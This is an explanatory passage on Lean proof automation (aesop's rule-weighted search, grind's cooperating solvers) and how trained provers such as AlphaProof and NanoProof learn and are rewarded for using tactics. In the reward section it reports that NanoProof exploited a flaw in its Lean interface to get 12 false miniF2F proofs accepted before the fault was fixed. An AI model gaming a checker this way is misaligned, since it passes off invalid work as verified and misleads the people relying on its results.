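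The user or trained prover has to supply whatever the list leaves out. In the Olympiad proof from the first section, AlphaProof supplied five hints and nlinarith found the multipliers. A prover that writes a useful hint contributes something nlinarith could not have produced. But a bare call to linarith adds little beyond the choice of tactic, and *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that provers often replace several steps of reasoning with a single such call.

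It is harder to say how much insight a hint shows, because programs can find some hints mechanically. Rocq's psatz tactic searches for a proof among all expressions that one can build from the hypotheses and arbitrary squares by adding and multiplying. If one of these expressions equals −1, the hypotheses contradict each other, since they would make every such expression at least 0. For example, the hypotheses −x² ≥ 0 and x − 1 ≥ 0 cannot both hold, because

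2(x − 1) + (x − 1)² + (−x²) = −1.

Psatz finds this identity using an external numerical optimiser. It tries expressions of increasing degree and, in theory, eventually finds a proof if one exists, but the optimiser works with approximations and may miss it. Such a tactic can search for (x − y)² without a hint from the user.

A prover can also find a hint by guessing. With two variables, the obvious squares to try are those of x, y, x − y and x + y, and Lean rejects the wrong ones, so a wrong guess only wastes time. Finding (x − y)² after a few attempts is therefore weak evidence of skill, especially if the prover has seen the same hint in human proofs. The Olympiad hints are stronger evidence, because nlinarith's list of squares and products would not have led AlphaProof to the bound it took from the inequality of means.

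## How aesop searches with weighted rules

Aesop supplies a general search procedure and leaves most of the rules to its users, whereas the arithmetic tactics run a fixed algorithm that users influence mainly through hints. Limperg and From (2023) built Aesop to spare people from proving facts that any reader finds obvious, such as that n * 2 is even or that [z, y, x] is a rearrangement of [x, y, z]. The name stands for "Automated Extensible Search for Obvious Proofs".

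An aesop rule can be any Lean tactic, but usually a person tags a theorem and chooses whether aesop should reason backwards or forwards with it. An example is the theorem that if the minimum of x and y is positive, then both x and y are positive. As an "apply" rule it works backwards, so to prove that both numbers are positive, aesop tries to prove that their minimum is. As a "forward" rule, it adds the hypothesis that both numbers are positive when there is already a hypothesis that their minimum is. As a "destruct" rule, it also deletes the old hypothesis.

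### Normalisation, safe and unsafe rules

Aesop prepares each new goal with normalisation rules. Each rule either proves the goal or replaces it with exactly one other goal, for instance by splitting the hypothesis "P and Q" into two hypotheses. Aesop tries these rules in a fixed order, returning to the start of the list after every success, until none applies. Aesop's other rules therefore never have to handle a hypothesis of the form "P and Q".

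Safe rules come next. When one succeeds, aesop never returns to the original goal. A built-in safe rule splits the goal "P and Q" into the goals P and Q. The split loses nothing, because if the whole statement is true then so are both halves, and it leaves aesop with fewer goals to revisit. Safe rules are also ordered, and the splitting rule comes late because a rule that changes a hypothesis would have to run twice if aesop had already split the goal.

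A logically safe rule can still lose proofs. Suppose an unsafe rule proves "P and Q" in one step, but no rule proves P or Q separately. Aesop first applies the safe rule that splits the goal, and never reaches the unsafe rule. Limperg's lecture slides *Aesop* (2024) therefore distinguish logical safety from safety relative to a rule set. Anyone who marks a rule as safe is also making a claim about the other rules, including any added later.

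Aesop turns to unsafe rules only when no safe rule works. It keeps the original goal open after using one, so that it can try others. Each unsafe rule has a percentage, called its success probability, which is a person's rough estimate of how likely the rule is to lead to a proof. Limperg's slides give these values for some built-in rules:

| Rule | Percentage |
|---|---|
| To prove that two pairs or functions are equal, prove that their components or values are equal | 80% |
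| If a hypothesis says "A implies B" and the goal is B, prove A | 75% |
| To prove "P or Q", prove P | 50% |
| To prove "P or Q", prove Q | 50% |
| To prove that some x has a property, leave x open and prove the property | 30% |

For rules whose value is less obvious, Limperg and From found it enough to pick a percentage from a short scale, from 1% for a last resort to 99% for a rule that almost always helps. They considered calculating the percentages from existing proofs instead. This might improve aesop's overall performance, but they expected it to break some proofs that had worked before, so people still estimate the percentages.

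Marking a rule as unsafe can matter more than the exact percentage assigned to it. *Aesop*, Limperg's user guide to the tactic, gives the example of a theorem that joining a list to the end of a non-empty list produces a non-empty list, and rates it at 50%. If the rule were marked safe, aesop would always try to show that the first list is non-empty, and would fail whenever only the second one is.

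### Choosing where to search next

Aesop records its search in an AND/OR tree. Below each goal are the rules it has applied to that goal, and below each rule are the new goals that the rule produced. One successful rule is enough to prove a goal, but a rule succeeds only when aesop has proved all the goals below it.

An example from Limperg's slides says that if A and C are true, then so is "A and (B or C)". The percentages are the priorities of the goals:

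```
A implies (C implies (A and (B or C)))     100%
  assume A and C:
    A and (B or C)                         100%
      split the goal:
        A                                  100%   a hypothesis
        B or C                             100%
          choose the left side:   B         50%   no proof
          choose the right side:  C         50%   a hypothesis
```

Unlike the line of tactics for "p or q or r" in the first section, aesop keeps both alternatives, so a wrong choice wastes time but does not make the proof fail.

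Aesop uses best-first search. At each step, it takes the open goal with the highest priority and applies the highest-rated rule that it has not yet tried there. The starting goal has priority 100%, and each unsafe rule applied on the way to a later goal multiplies the priority by that rule's percentage. Safe rules leave the priority unchanged.

Suppose two unsafe rules, rated 80% and 50%, apply to a goal G. The first produces the goal G₁ and the second produces G₂. Only one rule, rated 50%, applies to G₁.

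```
step   goal        rule   new goal
1      G  (100%)   80%    G₁, priority 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8
2      G  (100%)   50%    G₂, priority 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5
3      G₁ (80%)    50%    G₃, priority 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
4      G₂ (50%)    ...
```

Aesop returns to G in step 2 because G is still open and ranks above every goal below it. In step 3 it follows the more promising branch, but that branch's priority drops to 0.4. Aesop therefore turns to G₂, although a lower-rated rule produced it, and comes back to G₃ only if G₂ leads to no goal rated higher than G₃. A depth-first search would have gone directly from G₁ to G₃. The Aesop documentation's *Aesop.Options.Public* lists depth-first and breadth-first search as alternatives, but both ignore the priorities except when deciding which rule to apply first.

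The products are not real probabilities. A rule that produces five goals gives each one the same priority it would give a single goal, although all five need proofs. Multiplication also favours short proofs. Ten steps at 75% each give a path a priority of about 6%, lower than a single step at 10%.

Low percentages let users include rules that could otherwise run forever. For example, a case split on a list x considers an empty list and a list a :: t. Since t is also a list, the rule applies again. If a user rates the rule at 10%, a second split lowers the priority to 1%, so aesop tries almost everything else first. If there is no proof to find, aesop keeps splitting until it reaches a limit on the depth of the tree or the number of rule applications.

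When aesop fails, it shows the goals that remain after applying only the normalisation and safe rules. A user can prove these by hand and then turn the steps into new rules, so that aesop can prove the original goal, and perhaps similar ones, by itself.

### Goals that share an unknown

Some rules leave a value to be decided later. To prove a < d, it is enough to find an x with a < x and x < d. Used backwards, this rule produces the goals a < ?x and ?x < d, where ?x is a value that aesop has not yet chosen. The proof of one goal now affects the other. In an example from Limperg's slides, the hypotheses are:

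```
h₁: a < b
h₂: a < c
h₃: c < d
```

Both h₁ and h₂ prove a < ?x. Using h₁ sets ?x to b and leaves b < d, which does not follow from the hypotheses. Using h₂ sets ?x to c and leaves c < d, which is h₃. A depth-first search could try h₁, fail, and undo the choice before trying h₂, but best-first search switches between branches, so it has to keep both possibilities at the same time.

Limperg and From solved this by copying goals. When a rule gives ?x a value, aesop copies the other goals that contain ?x, fills in the value, and places the copies below that rule:

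```
a < d
  use transitivity:
    a < ?x
      use h₁, so ?x = b:   b < d   no proof
      use h₂, so ?x = c:   c < d   proved by h₃
    ?x < d
      use h₃, so ?x = c:   a < c   proved by h₂
```

A proof of a < ?x now includes a proof of the other goal for the same value of ?x, and vice versa, so Aesop needs to prove only one of the two.

Closing a goal with a matching hypothesis is usually safe, but committing to h₁ in the example would make the proof fail. Aesop therefore treats any safe rule that gives an unknown a value as an unsafe rule with a rating of 90%. It does not let normalisation rules create unknowns or give them values.

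Limperg and From conjecture that their method finds every proof the rules allow, as long as the search eventually tries every rule on every goal. But the method can be very slow. When several goals contain several unknowns, aesop makes many copies, and it works on each copy from scratch even when the next steps do not depend on an unknown's value. Limperg's guide recommends adding rules like transitivity to individual calls, not to the default set.

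Aesop also depends on its rules to supply the values. If the rules include the theorem n < n + 1, aesop can use it to prove n < ?m, which sets ?m to n + 1. It has no other way to generate candidate values, so it is weak on existence proofs that need a new expression.

### Simp inside the search

One of aesop's built-in normalisation rules runs `simp_all`, a version of simp that simplifies the goal and the hypotheses and uses the hypotheses to simplify each other. It uses the whole default simp set, plus any lemmas registered only for aesop. Since aesop normalises every goal it visits, one call to aesop can run simp many times, and Limperg's slides list this among aesop's performance problems.

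Sometimes simp leaves little for aesop's search to do. In the example with A, B and C, `simp_all` would use the hypotheses to replace A and C with True, finishing the proof before aesop had to choose between B and C. In another example, from Limperg's guide, aesop proves that (xs ++ ys) ++ zs equals xs ++ (ys ++ zs) once the user has set up the induction, but the guide notes that `simp_all` would have been enough.

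Aesop also inherits simp's weaknesses. If simp rewrites [x] ++ xs to x :: xs, aesop's rules about ++ no longer match the result. A hypothesis such as n = n + 0 can make simp loop. Limperg and From ran into this twice in their tests and stopped the loops by telling simp not to use the hypotheses. Adding a simp tag to a lemma elsewhere in the library can change which goals aesop proves.

Users can register other automation, including `linarith`, as rules. A proof consisting only of `aesop` may therefore rely on simp lemmas, tagged theorems, hand-set percentages and an arithmetic algorithm. `aesop?` prints a script of the steps, which makes it easier to see what contributed, though the script sometimes needs repairs. The use of other automation within `aesop` also complicates experiments on trained provers, since a prover forbidden to call `simp` can still use the simp set through `aesop`.

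### Rule sets for particular fields

Users can put rules in a named set that aesop uses only on request. Mathlib's `continuity` and `measurability` tactics work this way. `measurability` proves a condition that functions must meet before they can be integrated. The tactic `aesop_cat` handles routine proofs in category theory.

A textbook would prove that x² + sin x is continuous by following the way the function is built. Squaring and sine are continuous, and the sum of two continuous functions is continuous. If each of these facts is a rule, aesop can take the function apart in the same order. The people who write such a rule set encode a field's standard method, and the next user only has to name the tactic. Lean 3's `continuity` and `measurability` tactics searched more or less depth-first, and Limperg and From expected aesop to replace them.

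### Tests on lists and logic

Limperg and From tested aesop on the first 200 lemmas in Mathlib's basic file on lists. They left out 27 that only restated definitions or used concepts missing from Lean 4 at the time. Of the other 173, aesop proved 109 (63%) without help and 163 (94%) when they set up the necessary inductions by hand. Unlike Boyer and Moore's waterfall, aesop does not attempt induction, because Limperg considers the known techniques for it complex, rather slow and not entirely reliable.

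Four of the ten failures were on existence statements. In one, aesop could not find lists s and t such that l = s ++ a :: t, given that a is in the list l. Two more were due to lemmas missing from the library, and in the remaining four the rules did not work as intended.

These results measure the choice of rules as much as the search. Whenever Limperg and From proved a lemma that looked like a good general rule, they added it to the rule set for later proofs. They also wrote extra rules for individual calls in 48 of the 163 successes, most often the low-rated case split on lists. They did not use a standard set of test problems because they thought the score would mean little, since aesop proves few theorems without a large rule set and they could solve many test problems by adding just the right rules.

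Using aesop throughout was convenient but made checking slower. Lean took 6.25 seconds to check that version, compared with 2.48 seconds for proofs that people had written to run fast.

In a second test, Limperg and From used aesop to help verify a small program that proves statements of propositional logic. After a manual induction, aesop completed many of the supporting proofs. In one proof, two of the rules could rearrange lists of formulas in any order, and aesop failed to find the order the proof needed. Limperg and From argue that best-first search was still important here, since a depth-first search might have rearranged the lists forever.

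### Isabelle's auto and Rocq's eauto

Aesop most resembles Isabelle's auto, which also combines simplification with safe and unsafe rules. Isabelle's auto searches depth-first, without aesop's percentages or separate normalisation phase. Rocq's auto and eauto are even simpler, as they apply rules depth-first up to a set depth, backtrack when they get stuck, and have no safe or normalisation rules. In all of these tactics, users can choose which theorems the search may use.

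Limperg and From criticise Isabelle's auto as hard to predict. They found almost no documentation of its search, and experienced users reported adding and removing rules until a proof works. Limperg and From designed a competing tactic, so they have some reason to stress this, but Kappelmann, who builds proof-search tools for Isabelle, also regards auto as only partly transparent. Auto and eauto search recursively, so they leave no tree for a user to examine afterwards. Aesop's search tree is ordinary data in Lean, which people can study to find out why a proof failed. Kappelmann suggests that machine-learning provers could train on such data to search better.

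Aesop is less flexible in other ways. Kappelmann points out that storing new information in the tree requires editing aesop's source code. Kappelmann's own framework, Zippy, is meant to allow such additions and includes a best-first search for Isabelle modelled on aesop. Aesop's simple design also limits its power, and Limperg and From acknowledge that it has no arithmetic beyond what simp provides.

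### Rules from a language model

A rule in aesop has the same percentage on every goal it matches, even when a person could see at once that it will not help. The `search_proof` tactic in *Lean Copilot* (Song, Yang and Anandkumar, 2024) deals with this by running a language model on each goal during aesop's search and adding the tactics that the model generates to the available rules. The model's confidence scores guide the search, so nobody has to estimate in advance how useful each generated tactic will be.

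They compared the two on *Mathematics in Lean*, a textbook. On average, `search_proof` automated 74.2% of the steps in a proof, against 40.1% for aesop alone. A person using the tools had to enter an average of 2.08 steps by hand with `search_proof` and 3.86 with aesop. The search mattered as well as the model, because `search_proof` automated 27% more than a tool that used the same model to suggest one tactic at a time.

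The model clearly helped, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret. Aesop depends on people writing rules for each subject, and Limperg acknowledges in slides that the default set lacks many. Some of the gap may therefore come from missing rules that a person could have added. The model can also suggest calls to simp or linarith, and it was trained on human proofs from Mathlib. Its own contribution is choosing a tactic and lemmas to suit the goal, which aesop cannot do with its fixed percentages.

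A cleaner comparison would keep the search the same and change only the source of the rules. In an online discussion (Yang and Rute, 2023), Kaiyu Yang, who also worked on Lean Copilot, suggested putting two tactic generators in separate aesop rule sets and running aesop on the same problems with each set.

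## How grind combines several reasoning engines

Aesop can call linarith as one of its rules, but linarith either proves a goal or fails, so the other rules can't use its intermediate results. Lean's grind instead runs several reasoning engines that share their partial results. Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, and Kim Morrison developed it. *The grind Tactic* (de Moura, 2025) dates its release to August 2025, with Lean 4.22. They modelled grind on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, programs such as cvc5 that combine case analysis with special procedures for arithmetic and other subjects.

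Grind always works by contradiction. It adds the negation of the goal to the hypotheses and keeps deriving facts until some of them conflict. The Lean Language Reference's *The grind tactic* compares the collected facts to a whiteboard that every engine reads from and writes on. Each fact comes with its own proof, so the kernel can check the result as usual.

### Terms that are equal

The congruence closure engine tracks equalities. It sorts equal terms into classes, and a new equation merges two classes. If x and y are in the same class, then f(x) and f(y) must be too, for any function f, so one merge can cause others.

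Suppose that x = y and f(y) = g(y), and the goal is f(x) = g(x). The classes develop like this:

```
after x = y:         {x, y}   {f(x), f(y)}   {g(x), g(y)}
after f(y) = g(y):   {x, y}   {f(x), f(y), g(x), g(y)}
```

The opposite of the goal is f(x) ≠ g(x), but both terms are now in one class. This is a contradiction, so the proof is complete. Grind also reaches a contradiction when a class contains two values that can't be equal, such as the empty list and a :: t.

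Congruence closure is much older than Lean. The documentation of `cc`, an earlier Lean tactic based on it, cites a 1980 paper by Nelson and Oppen as the starting point.

### Lemmas that match up to equality

E-matching brings in lemmas from the library. Each lemma has a pattern, and when a term fits the pattern, grind adds the lemma to the whiteboard with the matching values filled in.

Grind can use a known equation to match a term to a lemma's pattern. In an example from the Lean Language Reference's *E‑matching*, the lemma is g(f(x)) = x, and its pattern is the left-hand side. The hypothesis is f(b) = a, and the goal is g(a) = b. The hypothesis puts a and f(b) in the same equivalence class, so g(a) matches g(f(x)) with x = b. Grind therefore adds g(f(b)) = b. Congruence closure gives g(a) = g(f(b)), so g(a) = b follows.

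Simp can prove this too, but only if the user reverses the hypothesis by writing `← h`.

### Truth values and cases

Grind puts true statements in the same class as True and false ones in the same class as False. The Lean Language Reference's *Constraint Propagation* describes small rules that work out the consequences whenever a statement joins either class. If "A and B" is true, so are A and B. If "A or B" is true and A is false, B is true. If the condition of an if-then-else expression is true, the expression equals its first branch.

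When such rules are not enough, grind considers cases. Suppose that "if c then x else y" equals 0, and the goal is to prove that x = 0 or y = 0. Grind assumes that neither is 0. If c is true, the expression equals x, so x = 0, which contradicts the assumption. If c is false, the same happens with y.

Each split multiplies the work, so grind splits only certain kinds of expression by default. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Case Analysis*, these include if-then-else expressions and pattern matches, but not hypotheses of the form "A implies B" unless A is an arithmetic statement. Library authors can have grind split their own definitions by tagging them with `grind cases`. In one example, `Not30` has two cases, for numbers above 30 and numbers below 30, and grind can't prove that such a number differs from 30 until the definition is tagged. With a stronger tag, `grind cases eager`,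 grind splits hypotheses of the tagged form during preprocessing, before the main search. During the search, grind skips splits that it has already resolved or that are not yet ready.

### Solvers for integers and polynomials

The integer solver tries to build a counterexample by assigning integers to the variables one at a time. Suppose it has set x = 1, and 3 must divide 3y + x + 1. No y works, because 3y + 2 is never a multiple of 3. The solver derives that 3 must divide x + 1, whatever y is, and tries a different x. If the constraints leave no possible values, it has found a contradiction. The Lean Language Reference includes as an example the inequalities that Pugh called a nightmare, which grind proves contradictory and omega does not.

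A second solver handles polynomial equations in commutative rings, which are number systems with addition, subtraction and multiplication that follow the usual laws. The Lean Language Reference's *Algebraic Solver (Commutative Rings, Fields)* describes it as similar to Knuth-Bendix completion, with the polynomial equations as its rules. One of the examples has the hypotheses x²y = 1 and xy² = y, and the goal yx = 1. Both equations apply to x²y²:

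```
x²y² = (x²y)y = y
x²y² = x(xy²) = xy
```

So xy = y. Multiplying both sides by x gives x²y = xy, and since x²y = 1, xy = 1. The solver sets the direction of each rule automatically.

Grind also has a solver for linear inequalities in ordered systems such as the reals, much like linarith.

### Two engines on one goal

Some goals need facts to pass from one engine to another. In an example from Lean's manual, f is a function from integers to integers, and the goal is f(x + y) = 0:

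```
hypotheses:            f(x) = 0,  0 ≤ y,  y ≤ 1,  y ≠ 1
opposite of the goal:  f(x + y) ≠ 0
integer solver:        y = 0, so x + y = x
congruence closure:    f(x + y) = f(x) = 0
```

The last line contradicts the second. Congruence closure cannot derive y = 0, because that takes arithmetic. The integer solver can derive it, but it treats f(x) and f(x + y) as unrelated unknowns. The manual shows that grind fails when the exchange of equalities is switched off. The error message includes the solver's attempted counterexample, in which x and y are both 0 but f(x) = 0 and f(x + y) = 4.

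De Moura (2026), in *From Decision Procedures to Proof Automation in Lean*, gives an example that needs three engines. The numbers a, b and c have sum 3, their squares have sum 5, and their cubes have sum 7. The function f returns a natural number, and the goal is

f(a⁴ + b⁴) + f(9 − c⁴) ≠ 1.

The polynomial solver derives a⁴ + b⁴ = 9 − c⁴. Congruence closure then shows that the two values of f are equal, and the integer solver finishes the proof because twice a natural number can't be 1. A mathematician would probably divide the argument at the same points, but would be more likely to get the first equation from the standard identities for sums of powers.

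### Choosing the patterns

Grind's engines are general algorithms, but people still choose which lemmas it may use and when. They do this mostly with tags:

| Tag | What triggers the lemma |
|---|---|
| `grind =` | The left-hand side of its equation |
| `grind =_` | The right-hand side |
| `grind _=_` | Either side |
| `grind →` | Terms from its hypotheses |
| `grind ←` | Terms from its conclusion |

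An author can also write the pattern by hand, and the choice can decide whether grind finds a proof. Take the lemma g(f(x)) = x again, and suppose that f(b) = a, f(c) = a, and the goal is b = c. With the pattern g(f(x)), grind fails because g appears nowhere in the problem. With the shorter pattern f(x), it adds g(f(b)) = b and g(f(c)) = c. Since f(b) = f(c), the left-hand sides are equal, so b = c. This is the textbook argument that a function with an inverse never takes the same value twice, and grind finds it only because a person chose a pattern that introduces g.

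Some patterns more closely resemble a mathematician's habits. The Lean Language Reference's *Annotating Libraries for grind* suggests using the identity sin²x + cos²x = 1 whenever both sin x and cos x have appeared. The polynomial solver can then use it like any other equation. Triggering it on either function alone would be more aggressive.

Patterns that are too general fill the whiteboard with terms. Suppose the lemma s(x) = s(x + 1) has the pattern s(x). From s(0), grind gets s(1), which matches again and gives s(2), and so on. By default, grind stops after five rounds of E-matching. A second limit caps how many lemma applications in a row can lead to a term, and it stops the same chain at s(8) if the user allows 20 rounds.

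These limits also block some valid proofs. In one example, the goal is to prove that a recursively defined list of all numbers below 20 has more than 10 elements. Each use of the definition reveals one more element, so grind runs out of rounds before it reveals enough of them. It succeeds when the user raises the limits.

An author can also attach conditions to a pattern. For example, one lemma about reversing lists keeps producing longer chains of reversals unless the author forbids its use when the function involved already ends with a reversal. A command called `#grind_lint` helps authors find such lemmas. The general advice is to tag a lemma only if grind should use it every time its pattern matches. De Moura has seen the effect of doing otherwise in Z3, an SMT solver whose users report proofs that took millions of lemma instances when only a handful mattered.

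### Which of simp's decisions remain

Simp replaces one side of an equation with the other and discards the old expression. The Lean Language Reference's *Congruence Closure* notes that grind keeps both expressions, so a user doesn't have to choose a direction for each hypothesis.

Conflicts between rules also matter less in grind than in simp. In an earlier example, simp had the rules f(g x) = a and g b = c but could not prove f(g b) = a, because it replaced g b with c first. If both rules trigger on their left-hand sides, grind adds both equations and keeps the term f(g b), so it can finish the proof.

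Direction still matters in some places. A lemma tagged `grind =` does nothing until its left-hand side appears. Grind also simplifies expressions with one-way rules before it adds them to the whiteboard, and these rules can get in the way of E-matching. The E-matching chapter of the Lean Language Reference warns about such a case:

```
simplification rule:   f(x, 0, 1) = 1
E-matching lemma:      f(1, x, 1) = 1
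hypothesis:            c = 1
goal:                  f(c, 0, c) = 1
```

The simplification rule does not match the goal because simplification does not use the hypothesis c = 1. E-matching uses it and produces f(1, 0, 1) = 1, which would prove the goal. But the simplifier turns this fact into True before grind can record it, so the proof fails.

Much of the work of building the simp set carries over to grind. The Lean Language Reference recommends that many simp lemmas also have the tag `grind =`. Lemmas that introduce an if-then-else expression are an exception. In the simp set, authors usually replace them with two conditional lemmas, but a single lemma is better for grind, which can split the cases itself. For grind, authors also have to decide which terms should trigger a lemma, which definitions are worth splitting, and how many rounds to allow.

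### Problems that do not suit grind

The documentation warns against using grind on problems with a huge number of cases, such as solving a 200-variable Sudoku, colouring a graph, or placing many queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. It recommends bv_decide for these, which passes the problem to a specialised solver outside Lean.

Grind is also weak on inequalities involving products. Unlike nlinarith, it can't prove that x² ≥ 0 for an integer x, because its integer solver treats x² as a separate unknown and sets it to −1. De Moura listed support for nonlinear inequalities as future work in 2025 and 2026.

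A third weakness of grind is that it struggles with proofs that need an intermediate step no pattern would produce. De Moura advises stating that step explicitly and then calling grind. The user or trained prover supplies the idea, much as either would supply a hint to nlinarith.

### Adoption in Mathlib

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Quick Start*, Lean's standard library came with grind tags, and the plan was to add them to Mathlib gradually, starting with the most used theories. By February 2026, de Moura had counted about 3,400 uses of grind in Mathlib, with an average reduction of 28% in lines of code. He also counted about 500 uses in each of three other projects, including Terence Tao's formal version of his analysis textbook. De Moura is one of grind's developers, and people presumably converted the proofs that grind shortened most, so the 28% is weak evidence about Mathlib's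 proofs in general.

His most striking example is a verification challenge by Leino, Merz and Shankar. The task is to write a function that simplifies nested if-then-else expressions and to prove that it works. One earlier solution in Lean took about 300 lines, and another used aesop with about 15 lines of manual proof. With grind, the main theorem has a one-line proof:

```lean
fun_induction normalize with grind +locals
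```

The first part of the line sets up an induction with one case for each branch of the function, and grind proves every case. A person still had to write the function, find a measure of size that shows it always stops, and state a stronger theorem than the challenge asked for. The same line works if the function stores its data in a tree instead of a hash table, because the library's developers had tagged the corresponding lemmas for both.

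Some users worry about relying on grind. In *Kim Morrison* (Morrison, 2026), an online discussion of a talk on grind, Iván Renison asked whether replacing proofs with grind would make Mathlib slower to compile. Ryan McCorvie asked whether changes to such an opaque tactic could break working proofs. Chris Henson replied that, in his experience, grind proofs break only occasionally, sometimes because he had tried to make the tactic do too much.

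Tags are hard to keep up to date in a library as large as Mathlib. Authors can mark a file as reviewed for grind. This affects `grind +suggestions`, an option that also uses lemmas proposed by an automatic selector. According to Lean's *Init.Grind.Annotated*, the selector leaves out theorems from reviewed files, on the assumption that a person has already tagged the useful ones.

### Interactive mode and other changes in 2026

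In its new interactive mode, grind lets users direct the engines themselves. De Moura's slides prove (cos x + sin x)² = 2 cos x sin x + 1 like this:

```lean
grind =>
  instantiate only [trig_identity]
  ring
```

The second line adds the identity for sin² and cos², and the third runs the polynomial solver. Users can also choose case splits and inspect the classes of equal terms. The command `grind?` can print the steps grind took as a script, and the script no longer depends on the library's tags.

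Lean's *Init.Grind.Tactics* lists several more changes. Another interactive mode, `sym`, does not start by negating the goal, so the user can decide when to introduce hypotheses and apply lemmas. A new limit caps the total number of branches in the search, whereas the manual describes a cap on the splits along each branch. The developers are also replacing the simp-based code that simplifies expressions before the search, and have added a temporary tactic to compare the old and new versions.

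Some of the engines are now available as separate tactics, including `lia` for integers and `grobner` for polynomials. Users can switch off individual solvers, for example with `grind -lia`. A prover barred from calling omega or linarith can still do much of the same arithmetic through grind, just as it can still use simp through aesop.

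## How trained provers acquire and use the tactics

A prover that can write `grind` or `nlinarith` on any line still has to learn when each one helps. Human strategy reaches it in four ways. Developers first pretrain a neural network on a large body of text, which may include published solutions to the problems they later test it on. They then train it on example proofs, mostly from Mathlib, which show which tactics people use on which goals. Each time the prover calls a tactic, the tactic carries out its authors' strategy. Finally, the developers choose a reward that determines which of several valid proofs the prover learns to prefer.

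In *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, Chen and Jiang (2026) describe a division of labour in which AI explores and Lean verifies. Tactics make this division less clear, because a call to nlinarith also runs a search inside Lean.

### The training of AlphaProof and NanoProof

AlphaProof is closed, but its developers have published the size of each training stage. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, built a much smaller prover on the same design and released its data, code and weights. The two compare as follows, where a token is a word or a piece of one:

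| | AlphaProof | NanoProof |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the network | 3 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
| Pretraining text | 300 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
| Proof steps from Mathlib | 300,000 | 258,000 |
| Problems for reinforcement learning | millions | 96,967 |
| Maximum store of steps from its own proofs | 60 million | 250,000 |
| Share of human examples during reinforcement learning | 10% | 10% |

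The last row matters because it means AlphaProof kept training on human examples throughout. Its first training on Mathlib was short, at 500 updates of 4,096 examples each, so the network trained on each human proof step about seven times. Reinforcement learning then ran for a million updates of the same size. AlphaProof's own proofs outnumbered the human examples nine to one in this stage, but if a tenth of every update came from the same 300,000 human steps, the network trained on each of them roughly another 1,400 times.

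For each of the hardest problems, Hubert and colleagues gave AlphaProof another round of reinforcement learning on millions of variants of that problem. The share of supervised examples rose to 25% in this round, and according to their training settings, these examples included samples from the main AlphaProof model as well as the Mathlib steps.

NanoProof depends even more on human examples. Its settings specify 100 new proof steps per round of reinforcement learning, and the reported run lasted 100 rounds. That would give it about 10,000 steps of its own, compared with 258,000 from Mathlib.

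Kripner and Straka also changed the human proofs before training on them. Mathlib proofs are compact, but a search needs small steps, so a program splits the proofs up. It turns a line that rewrites with three lemmas into three lines, and a chain of equations into a series of intermediate claims. None of the changes they describe expands a call to simp or linarith, so NanoProof trains on each call as a single step, as people wrote it.

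At pass@16, NanoProof solves 50.8% of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad and undergraduate problems. Kripner and Straka report that much larger language models now score far higher, with 88.1% for Goedel-Prover-V2 and 99.6% for Seed-Prover. They saw no improvement from also training on 64 million tokens of Lean code from GitHub between pretraining and the Mathlib stage. They did not test NanoProof without its automation tactics, so its score does not show how much each route contributes.

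### What the reward favours

NanoProof uses the same reward as AlphaProof, −1 for each tactic along the longest branch. This reward favours powerful tactics, and the best strategy is often to split a goal into pieces that a single call can finish. If one tactic divides a goal into ten cases and omega closes each one, the proof contains eleven tactic calls but scores −2, because each branch is only two steps long. A chain of three steps scores −3.

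However, AlphaProof and NanoProof both spend most of their training time on problems that they solve only sometimes. AlphaProof's settings give these problems a weight of 1 and reliably solved problems a weight of 0.001. NanoProof also gives less weight to any theorem for which it has found a one-tactic proof, since no shorter proof exists. A theorem that `simp` or `linarith` proves alone therefore soon stops contributing much to training.

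NanoProof also edits its own proofs before learning from them. A program removes each step that the rest of the proof can do without. In one case, NanoProof had to show that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) for every complex number x. It found a proof with 30 tactics, many of which swapped the terms of a sum or rewrote a subtraction as an addition. The program reduced it to three:

```lean
rw [← sub_eq_zero]
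ring_nf
norm_num
```

The first line moves everything to one side, so the goal becomes to show that a difference is 0. The tactic `ring_nf` expands the product and cancels x², which leaves 49 + 49i² = 0. Then `norm_num`, a tactic for calculations with numbers, uses i² = −1 to finish. The other 27 steps were unnecessary because the last two tactics could complete the proof without them. Only the short version enters the training data. In one typical run, the program shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic.

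A prover trained with a reward also learns to exploit faults in the checker. An early version of the interface between NanoProof and Lean did not pass every step to the kernel, and it accepted 12 false proofs that NanoProof found for miniF2F problems. Kripner and Straka fixed the fault and checked all the final proofs directly in Lean.

### Paying a prover to use automation

In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a reward for using automation tactics. Their prover is a language model with 7 billion parameters that writes a whole proof, then revises it using Lean's error messages. They gave each tactic a power value in advance, reasoning that one call to `ring`, `simp` or `linarith` can replace dozens of manual steps. If a proof succeeded, they added the average value of its tactics to the reward.

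They started from an existing prover, Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, which solved 63.1% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the results were:

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
| With a term for the number of tactics | 69.2% |
| With a term for the level of automation | 68.0% |
| With a term for the share of goals that each step closes | 67.2% |

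The automation reward scored 0.4 percentage points below plain success or failure, a difference of one problem out of 244. The other differences are two or three problems, and Ji and colleagues report a single figure for each reward, so chance could explain all the differences. The gain from counting tactics is especially hard to interpret because they describe fewer tactics as a sign of a better proof, but their formula, as printed, adds the count to the reward and so would favour proofs with more tactics.

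The result doesn't show that automation is unimportant to the prover, because the prover may have learned to use powerful tactics before it got any extra reward for using them. A plain reward already favours any tactic that leads to an accepted proof. A penalty for automation would have been more informative, because it would have shown whether the prover could find proofs that don't rely on it.

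### An Olympiad proof, part by part

The Olympiad inequality from the first section states that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃ·bᵇ·cᶜ·dᵈ < 1 for a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 with sum 1. AlphaProof's proof of it is short enough to identify which contributor supplied each part. In the version Hubert and colleagues published, hd is the hypothesis 0 < d and hdc is d ≤ c.

| Part of the proof | What it does | Where it came from |
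|---|---|---|
| `Real.geom_mean_le_arith_mean4_weighted` | States the weighted inequality of means | People proved it for Mathlib; the policy selected it |
| a, b, c, d as both weights and values | Gives aᵃ·bᵇ·cᶜ·dᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d² | The policy |
| `by linarith`, five times | Proves that a, b and c are not negative | linarith |
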